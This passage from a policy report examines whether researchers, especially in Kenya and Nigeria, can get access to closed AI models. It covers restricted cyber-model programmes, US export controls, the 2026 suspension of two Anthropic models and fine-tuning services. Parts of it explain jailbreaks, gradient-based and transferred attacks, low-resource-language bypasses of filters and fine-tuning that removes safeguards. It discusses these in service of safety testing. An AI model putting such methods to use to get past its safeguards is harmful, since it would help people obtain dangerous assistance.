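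Kenya might also struggle to use such access if a company offered it. Orembo welcomes the country's membership and its communications regulator's scheme for supervising new AI applications, but writes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported models and run independent tests. She proposes pooling scarce experts in a regional institute under the African Union. For now, the lack of capacity and the lack of access probably reinforce each other, since a government has little reason to hire testers for models they cannot access.

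### Defending systems and checking safety claims

A country left out of these programmes cannot use the model to defend its computers, and its researchers cannot check the developer's claims about the model's safety.

Excluded organisations lose less protection than the membership lists suggest. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, a Nairobi hospital that runs Linux is protected from that flaw once it installs the update. Help Net Security reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Companies can also sell the results of a model's work without giving customers the model. Since August, Anthropic has offered Mythos 5 through its code-scanning product, Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI lets security firms use its models in services for their clients,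 though only the firms can access the models themselves. A Kenyan bank could buy such a service.

But this protection is incomplete, because an American partner has no reason to scan a tax system that only Kenya uses. Updates also put anyone slow to install them at risk, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. According to Anthropic's June post, the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, which suggests that a hospital short of technical staff would gain little from access to the model alone.

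None of these substitutes helps a researcher who wants to check a safety claim. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that its users set. To find out whether it still does so when the limits are written in Swahili, the researcher in Nairobi would have to prompt the model herself, and neither a software update nor a scanning service lets her do that. Several of OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6-Cyber came from internal tests, so an outsider may have access to neither the model nor the test. A researcher in Berlin without approval is in the same position. Researchers in Britain and the United States may be as well, but their governments have institutes that can test some of these models.

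She would have trouble qualifying as a safety researcher, because none of the published criteria for these tiers mentions AI safety research. The closest is "safety testers", which Anthropic's June post listed among the groups it would prioritise in later expansions of Glasswing. The post did not define the term, and the October tiers have no such category. To enter the lowest tier as an individual, she would need a record of reporting software flaws, not of publishing on refusals in African languages. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires identification and a professional use case, and the programme is for security work. A safety researcher who also works in security might get in, but OpenAI restricts members to approved uses.

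### Does the danger justify the selection?

The companies have a strong case against releasing these models to everyone. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws Anthropic described, and built many of the exploits, without human guidance. Anthropic wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so restricting access would give defenders time to repair their systems before then. Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense because each repair protects many people.

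In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha replies from the Global South that selective access to models also means unequal access to early warning, testing and time to prepare. He argues that countries left out face the danger later, with less information and often with weaker institutions. This is a forecast, since he gives no example of a country that has suffered an attack because it lacked early access. It is plausible, because attackers will not confine themselves to countries whose companies had early access.

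Both arguments can be right. The danger is a reason to limit how many people have a model and to vet them carefully, but it does not determine who they should be. Commercial ties may have played some part in the choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three offer Claude through their cloud platforms. They also run systems that much of the world relies on, so Anthropic would probably have chosen them anyway.

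The danger is a weaker reason for excluding safety researchers. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. Supervised access for a few vetted researchers in Nairobi would add only a little to the risk the company had already accepted, because an unfamiliar institution takes longer to vet and someone could steal a badly protected account. Those are reasons to set conditions, such as working only on the provider's servers, and they apply equally to a small laboratory in Ohio.

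Political considerations affect the selection more openly. In its April announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The company now reviews every applicant for its highest tier together with the US government, so Kenya's grid operator would need a foreign government's involvement to test its own network at that level. Even approved members can lose access. In June, the US government used export-control powers to order the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

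## Export controls on models and chips

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before specified technology goes to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls that apply to AI. Since January 2025 the department has used them to regulate who may hold a model's weights, who may use a model, and who may buy or rent the chips that run models.

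### How export law reaches a model

The simplest kind of export is sending something abroad, such as Anthropic copying a model's weights to a university server in Nairobi. The law also recognises a "deemed export", in which nothing leaves the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A Boston laboratory that gave controlled weights to a Kenyan doctoral student would therefore be exporting them to Kenya.

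BIS usually sets licence requirements through published rules. It can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter binds only that company, and its customers may not learn of the letter until the product stops working. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that other departments review licence applications but not necessarily these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

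Answering a prompt is much less clearly an export, because the user never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives none of the underlying technology or source code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS's rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

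The best argument for treating a chat as a controlled release is distillation, in which someone trains a model on a vast number of another model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. But the essay in Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a controlled release, since object code is not one merely because someone might reconstruct the source code from it. Congress has also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, suggesting that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

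If using a model remotely counts as an export, the US government can require a licence for any test that a researcher in Nairobi runs through an American API.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first attempt to apply export controls to models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but it did not restrict access to models through APIs. It also required a licence to export advanced chips to any country.

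The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the reasons for the controls. Officials believed that advanced models could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They considered model weights especially hard to protect because a thief can instantly copy them to anywhere in the world. Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries, so a control aimed only at China would have been easy to evade.

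The rule made exceptions for companies in 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. All are high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The rule capped chip exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), and kept the strict existing controls on China and other adversaries.

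The caps were far above anything a university would need. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for language models, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

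The standard cap for a country was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, up to the end of 2027. Any buyer outside the most restricted countries could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A laboratory with one server of eight H100s would have used half a per cent of that allowance.

The controls on weights would not have interrupted most safety research either. Bureau of Industry and Security officials exempted open-weight models and wrote that the rule placed no new restrictions on apps or APIs. The researcher in Nairobi could have kept querying GPT models and downloading Llama. She would have needed a licence to receive the weights of a large closed model, but the providers were not offering them to her.

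The rule would have mattered if a provider such as OpenAI had agreed to lend a model's weights to a government safety institute for testing. An institute in Berlin might have received them under the exception for allies, subject to security conditions, while one in Nairobi would have needed a licence. Structured access on the provider's own servers would have avoided the problem, because the weights would have stayed there.

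None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. One of its reasons, quoted by Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and trade risks, was that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule remained in the regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

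### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration went further than the Diffusion Rule in one respect, because it stopped people from using a model as well as from holding its weights. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only vetted organisations could use it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

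The letter required Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but this included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign. Its existing method of blocking by country would not have been enough, because a Kenyan student in Boston connects from an American address. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

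Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company said that thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

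Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. The government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little to judge by. They could not run the test themselves because the suspension had made the model unavailable. Safety researchers anywhere who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors had to rely on Anthropic or the government, and both had an interest in the answer.

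The legal basis was also weak for such a broad order. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call the order's worldwide scope unprecedented. A wide order could make it harder for an intelligence service to use an account in a third country, but that reasoning would also justify cutting off foreigners from almost any capable model. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

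#### How access came back

The government restored access in stages, starting with approved American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Capacity's *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic model ban* (2026) reported that the list had about 100 names, all American. A Kenyan engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but an organisation in Kenya could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, and the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree to its return.

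On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic could again choose who used Mythos 5.

Europeans lost access too. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but Techzine reported that the agency learned after the order that access was no longer possible. Some existing members, including the American security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not explicitly mention. Techzine published its report before the government withdrew the controls, so ENISA may have regained its place.

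The suspension is therefore mixed evidence that restrictions fall harder on poorer countries. The order discriminated by nationality, but it treated rich allies no better than Kenya, and a researcher in Ohio lost and regained access to Fable 5 on the same dates as one in Nairobi. American organisations had an advantage only with Mythos 5, for about five days, and few safety researchers anywhere could use that model.

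#### Who lost work

The most detailed account of a loss in the Global South comes from Siglia, a South African start-up. Its co-founder Dewald van Staden had 275 software bots building digital products for clients and had spent Friday setting up new ones on Fable 5. On Sunday morning he found that all of them had stopped, according to an opinion piece in TechCentral. Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 for Americans as well, contrary to the piece's warning that American developers would keep unrestricted access while South Africans fell back on older models.

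The New Indian Express reported that Indian IT companies, start-ups and cybersecurity researchers had built Fable 5 into their work, and that American companies might have to block their Indian staff from using it. The article did not name any company or person that had lost anything.

There is no documented case of an AI safety researcher or evaluator in either country who lost work. This may be because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so few studies of it can have been far along. Such a loss would also be easy to miss, since a researcher halfway through a 10,000-prompt Swahili test would probably have waited, or switched to another model and mentioned the change in a line of her paper. If she waited and the provider changed the model's safeguards during the suspension, the replies from before and after would not be comparable, and she would have to pay to run the first half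 of the test again.

A longer suspension of an established model would do much more damage. If a similar letter had removed GPT-5.6 Sol while Azime and colleagues were using it as their judge, they would have had to find another model and rescore all the replies with it.

The letter may also have changed how companies behave, even without further letters. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which "trusted partners" get it early. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this process. A foreign researcher may therefore wait longer for a new model even though no law forbids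 her to use it.

Universities may become more cautious too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to identify which foreign nationals can reach a restricted model, including through internal tools that call an API automatically. An American university that followed this advice might exclude its Kenyan students or its partners in Nairobi from a project on a new model, in case the government later restricts the model.

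### Chips and remote computing after November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. American law already stopped them from buying the chips, but they could still use them remotely in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries on the restricted list Country Group D:5. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting that much computing power to these companies.

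The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says there is a high risk that someone in these countries will pass the chips on to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

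The effect on a university laboratory depends on where it is and whether it buys or rents chips. The table shows what happens when a local university tries to buy a server with H100s. It combines the licensing policy in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) with the country groups in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Those groups are as of October 2023, so a few countries may have changed groups since.

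| Location of the university | Licence needed? | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India | No | Does not apply |
| Egypt, Pakistan, Vietnam | Yes | Presumes approval |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | Yes | Decides case by case |
| DR Congo, Somalia, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Yes | Presumes denial |

A university in São Paulo is worse off under the new rule than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule. Despite its country tiers, the Diffusion Rule would have let the university buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The new rule abolishes that allowance, so even one server can require an application. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well Brazil enforces export controls, which the university cannot influence. A supplier may decide that selling one machine is not worth the paperwork. Even giving a used server to another Brazilian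 university could require a licence, because the rule covers transfers within the country.

The same university can still rent chips, because the exemption lets an American cloud company import them to its own data centre in São Paulo and the rule does not stop the university from using them there. The rule also does not restrict APIs or model downloads, so Brazilian researchers can still test closed models and retrain open-weight ones.

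The strictest restriction, on countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is older than the rule and has attracted much less attention. It also applies to companies based elsewhere whose parent is in one of these countries, such as a research company in Nairobi with a Congolese parent. A researcher in Goma who wanted to run a large open-weight model on her university's own H100s would need a licence, which BIS refuses by default. She could legally rent a few chips abroad, since the new limit on renting starts at about 760 H100s. But BIS adds together the computing power that a data centre provides to all companies from the restricted countries, and expects exporters to know who those customers are, so a cautious data centre might find it simpler to turn her away.

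The government's concern about diversion is reasonable, given that Chinese companies have obtained chips through other countries. Its legal power to restrict chip rentals is more doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity falls outside its rules, and that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The risk of diversion gives little reason to require a licence for a single university server with eight H100s, which is about 1% of the amount that BIS treats as significant when a Chinese company rents them.

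### The comparison with encryption

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, compares the June suspension with the encryption controls of the 1990s. At the time, the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and American companies either sold weaker versions abroad or left foreign markets. In her account, the controls ended because open-source programs made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together and businesses wanted to sell. The European Union won relief for its members first, and African countries benefited later without having had a say. She warns that AI could develop the same two tiers, with full capability in America and a weaker version elsewhere.

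A weaker foreign version of a model would be a particular problem for safety research. When encryption was restricted, buyers could see the difference, because exported web browsers commonly used 40-bit keys and American ones used 128-bit keys. A provider can change a hosted model without any visible sign. If foreigners received a different version, a researcher in Nairobi might unknowingly publish results about a model that Americans never use. There is no evidence that this has happened. The two tiers that do exist, Fable and Mythos, divide customers by whether Anthropic has approved them.

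The comparison is less useful for predicting how such controls end. A competent programmer anywhere can turn an encryption method into a working program, and no government could switch off a copy once it was abroad. A leading AI model takes thousands of chips to train, and the provider can disable a hosted one within hours, as Anthropic did. None of the pressures that Abdillahi describes clearly ended the June controls. Anthropic negotiated their removal with the government in less than three weeks, and African governments had no part in the talks.

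Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to the open-source encryption programs. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and American regulations generally exclude software that is already widely available. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China has its own export controls. In 2020 its government added personalised recommendation systems and interactive AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to a list of technologies that need an export licence. It is unclear whether the list covers the weights of language models, and Chinese companies have continued to publish them. A laboratory in Nairobi that switched to Chinese models to escape American controls would depend on the Chinese government continuing to allow their release.

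## Studying and fine-tuning a closed model through its provider

Suppose that no country list, identity check or export rule blocks a researcher in Kano, in northern Nigeria, and that she has a working account and a budget for the API. She finds that a closed model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. She wants to know why this happens and how to fix it.

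### Two faults that look the same

Providers often surround a closed model with filters, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model writes. A harmful request can therefore meet two barriers. The filter may block it, and if the filter lets it through, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. Let *f* be the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and *r* the share of the remainder that the model refuses. Together they stop this share:

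*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

Suppose that in English the provider's filter blocks 80% of harmful requests and the model refuses 80% of those that get through. Of every 100 harmful requests, the filter blocks 80 and the model refuses 16, so 96 are stopped. In Hausa, the researcher counts only 80 stopped. This could happen because the filter blocks nothing in Hausa while the model still refuses 80%, or because the filter still blocks 80 and the model refuses none of the other 20.

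| | Filter blocks | Model refuses, of the rest | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Hausa, if the filter misses the language | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Hausa, if the safety training is weak | 80% | 0% | 80% |

She can measure only the last column, but the right repair depends on the other two. A filter that misses Hausa requests needs Hausa training examples or a translation step in front of it, while a model with weak safety training needs safety fine-tuning. The wrong repair may seem to work. If the filter is at fault, training the model to refuse 96% of Hausa requests would bring the total up to the English level, but a jailbreak that defeated those refusals would also get past the filter.

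Outputs offer some clues about whether a refusal came from a filter or the model. A filter may return an error or a stock message, while a model usually words its refusal to fit the request. The researcher could also paste the harmful Hausa text into a harmless task, such as counting the words. A block would suggest a filter, since the model is unlikely to refuse such a task. But a provider can make a filter's message look like the model's own, so these clues aren't conclusive.

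She could settle the question with access that the provider keeps to itself. If she could run the model without its filters, she could measure *r* directly. The base model, from before it was trained to refuse, would show whether safety training had changed the model's behaviour in Hausa at all, and the training data would show whether any of the examples were in Hausa. The activations would show whether the model represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway, as Aziz and colleagues found in open-weight models.

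### What testers can learn from outputs

The difficulty in Kano matches one of Casper and colleagues' objections to relying on black-box access, which is that testers who see only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. They also argue that outputs give little help in fixing a model. The main remedy is to train the model on examples it got wrong, which may leave the cause in place, require a great many examples or introduce new faults.

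Black-box access also limits how thoroughly a tester can probe a model for harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues list four techniques that need only outputs: standard test sets, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error, and attacks developed on another model and then tried on the target. With the weights, a tester can also calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would move the model towards a harmful answer. A program can use the gradient to search for a working attack far more efficiently. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so someone writing requests in ordinary Hausa would be very unlikely to find them.

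A test that finds no failures gives limited assurance. If the model answers none of *n* randomly chosen harmful requests, the researcher can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 requests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 harmful answers per million requests. The limit does not apply to kinds of request that she did not think to include.

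Internal evidence could sometimes support a stronger conclusion. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may pander to its users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model does not treat the two differently. They acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for studying outputs, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can use the same method on any model, regardless of its internals, and the provider takes fewer risks than with deeper access. The results also reflect how the system behaves in practice. This matters in Kano because a fraudster writing in Hausa uses the model with its filters in place. If those filters work, testing the model without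 them would overstate the danger. The researcher needs only outputs to establish that the product fails in Hausa and roughly how often.

The two positions are compatible, because access can be necessary without being sufficient. Outputs can show that a safeguard fails, but they are much weaker evidence about why it fails or whether worse failures remain. Providers have an interest in how much access regulators require. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

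The researcher can get around part of the problem by working on an open-weight model first. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were generated on an open-weight model. She could generate attacks on one that handles Hausa, then try them on the closed model. A successful attack would reveal a weakness in the closed model, but a failed one would prove little, since the two models may differ.

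### How a fine-tuning service works

If the provider offers fine-tuning, a researcher can try to fix the model without having its weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud, describe much the same steps.

She starts by writing a file of examples that each pair a prompt with the reply she wants, such as a request for a phishing message in Hausa and a refusal in Hausa. She should add harmless requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything in Hausa. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

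The provider may then screen the file. In 2025, Microsoft checked training data automatically, and a job failed if the data contained harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft told the customer which categories had caused the failure, such as hate or violence, and did not charge for the failed job. Such a screen might reject the researcher's file, because a file that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests has to contain harmful requests. It might also pass a Hausa file that it would have rejected in English, if it works as poorly in Hausa as she suspects the filter does.

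Next the researcher chooses a model, and the provider trains a copy on its own machines. OpenAI calls the starting point a "base model", but it is a finished model, such as GPT-4.1, that has already had safety training. Training can take minutes or hours. In OpenAI's published sample job, 1,700 tokens of training took about 15 minutes. The researcher can follow a few measures, including the share of tokens in her examples that the model predicts correctly. These measure how well the model has learned the examples, but not what else has changed inside it.

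The provider tests a fine-tuned model before the researcher can use it. OpenAI checks 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. It blocks any model that fails too many tests in any one category and tells the researcher which categories caused the block. OpenAI does not specify which languages the tests use. If most of the prompts are in English, a model that no longer refuses harmful requests in Hausa might pass.

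If the copy passes, she receives a name to use in API calls and versions saved after each of the last three passes through her data. She never receives the weights. Microsoft charges by the hour to keep a fine-tuned model available, even if nobody uses it, and takes it offline after 15 days without a call. At an illustrative $2 an hour, 15 days would cost $720 and 30 days would cost $1,440, which is more than the $1,000 that most of the paying users in the Zindi survey could afford.

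Her fix would also reach very few people, because it would change only her private copy. Anyone in Kano who used the public model would still get the same harmful answers. She could build a safer Hausa service on her copy, or send her examples to the provider and hope it used them.

#### Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Providers have good reason to test the models customers train, because a criminal could use a fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety measures. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid these measures in a language model.

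A safety researcher may want to do the same thing to find dangerous abilities that refusals normally hide. The provider's tests would then block the model she needs to study. This is a reason to exempt approved researchers, not to drop the tests. A hosted copy is easier to control than downloaded weights because the provider can monitor its use and delete it.

### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

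The services differ widely in late 2026, and a new customer has fewer choices than an established one.

| Service | Closed models available for fine-tuning | Position of a new customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Excluded since May 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure (May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; GPT-5 in private preview | Open for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; too late for GPT-4o |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others | Open |
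| Amazon Bedrock (June 2026) | Claude 3 Haiku; Amazon's Nova models | Open for Nova; unclear for Claude |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a job. On 14 January, OpenAI will switch off GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January, the last possible day, could use the resulting model for nine days.

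Microsoft kept some of these models available for longer. In February 2026, it announced that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o, but customers had to start by 31 March. Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud also offers a preview of reinforcement learning, in which customers supply a rule for scoring replies instead of example answers.

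The choice was much narrower for Claude. In June, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. Google's cloud was due to stop serving that model on 23 August, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. Amazon keeps a separate schedule, but it bars new customers from any model it classes as "legacy", according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, so new customers may already be unable to use Claude 3 Haiku there.

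The researcher in Kano could therefore use Google, though not for its latest models. Google released three Gemini 4 models to cloud customers in November and did not list fine-tuning as a feature of any of them. If she found the Hausa fault in Gemini 4, she would have to try her repair on Gemini 3.8 Flash and could only guess whether it would also work on Gemini 4.

A researcher in Kano who fine-tunes a closed model would also have to send her data out of Africa. Google runs tuning jobs for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the United States and the European Union, Amazon listed only American regions, and Microsoft's standard regions for OpenAI models were in the United States and Sweden. A researcher in Berlin can therefore keep patients' messages in the European Union, but the Kano researcher's ethics board may not allow her to send them abroad.

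### Updates and retirement

The researcher has to record which version of the model she used so that others can repeat her tests. OpenAI accepts both `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` as model names, and the dated name refers to a single version. A provider can switch an undated name, or one that ends in "latest", to a newer version without any change to her program.

Even if a model's name includes a date, the provider may still change the filters around it. If the Hausa failures disappeared between March and June, the researcher could not tell whether the provider had improved a filter or replaced the model behind an undated name. She could rerun the same 200 prompts every week as a control, which would show that something had changed but not what it was.

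A model's retirement is easier to notice, but researchers cannot work around it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. If the researcher submitted a study of GPT-5 to a conference in September and the reviewers asked in January for 500 more prompts, she could not run them. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement, which may suit a business, but tests on GPT-6.1 Sol cannot show whether a finding about GPT-5 was right. If a provider retired a model that a study used only as a judge, as Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, other teams would also be unable to score new models on the same scale.

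OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for a specialised version, while a preview model may get only about two weeks. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both were generally available. It is also closing its tool for running evaluations on 30 November, so teams that built their tests there have to move them.

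Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that keeping old models public is costly and complex. The company has promised to preserve its models' weights, which would let it make past models available again, as it hopes to do at some point. Until a model is available again, its preserved weights don't help a researcher who wants to repeat an old test on it.

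Fine-tuned models are the most fragile, because they disappear when the base model does. The researcher in Kano would still have her file of examples and could use it to train a different model, if any provider still offered fine-tuning. While the original model was available, she could probably reproduce her result by repeating the training. Microsoft lets customers set a seed, a number that controls the random choices in training, and says that the same seed and settings should give the same result except in rare cases.

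### Training other models on a closed model's answers

Writing thousands of safety examples in Hausa by hand is slow, so a researcher may want a closed model to draft them. The leading American providers' terms have long forbidden customers from using outputs to develop competing models. The rule is meant to stop distillation, but it can also affect someone who only wants to train a small model to refuse fraud requests in Hausa.

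Her position depends on what she does with the outputs. Using a closed model to score replies, as Azime and colleagues did, does not train a model. Training a Hausa filter for a clinic's own chatbot hardly competes with OpenAI. Her position is less clear if she sells the filter to other companies, because some providers offer their own filters. It is even less clear if she trains a general Hausa assistant that people might use instead of ChatGPT. A provider would probably not pursue a small laboratory over any of these uses, but a university lawyer or a funder may still refuse to take the risk.

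If a researcher releases training examples, some of them written by a closed model, a company could use them to train a competing model, and it may be unclear whether the researcher has broken the provider's terms. Recording which examples the closed model wrote can reduce this risk, because users can then leave them out. Anyone who wants to use Grok 3 to draft training data, as Azime and colleagues used it to draft test prompts, would need to check xAI's terms first.

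In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI suggests one kind of distillation, in which developers collect good answers from a large OpenAI model and use them to train a smaller OpenAI model. The resulting model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the wind-down has closed this option to new users. The researcher can instead pay Hausa speakers to write the training examples, which costs more but gives her requests that people in Kano might make. She could also generate the examples with an open-weight model if its licence permits this, though its Hausa may be worse.

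### Where contacts inside a company help

Most of these limits apply equally to outside researchers in Kano, Berlin and Ohio. They see the same outputs, cannot inspect the filters, lose access to GPT-5 on the same day, and are bound by the same terms on outputs.

Knowing someone at the provider helps when a researcher needs an exception or an answer. An engineer could tell the researcher in one message whether a filter or the model had stopped her English request, which 10,000 more prompts might not reveal. Casper and colleagues count technical help from a developer's staff as a useful form of access in its own right. Someone who has worked at the company, or whose supervisor has, knows whom to ask. Microsoft's private preview of fine-tuning for GPT-5 was also closed to the general public. OpenAI tells customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date to contact its sales team,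 which may be able to provide dedicated capacity. A sales team is unlikely to make exceptions for a small laboratory.

People without contacts at a provider may have to ask for access in public. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone building a job-interview app asks the company to let the project fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The developer had an active, paid account but could see only older models on the list for tuning. This is a single request from outside safety research, and it isn't evidence of how Google treats applicants from poorer countries. It does show that a paying customer may still need approval to tune a model during a limited preview. General availability removes that need, as it has for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

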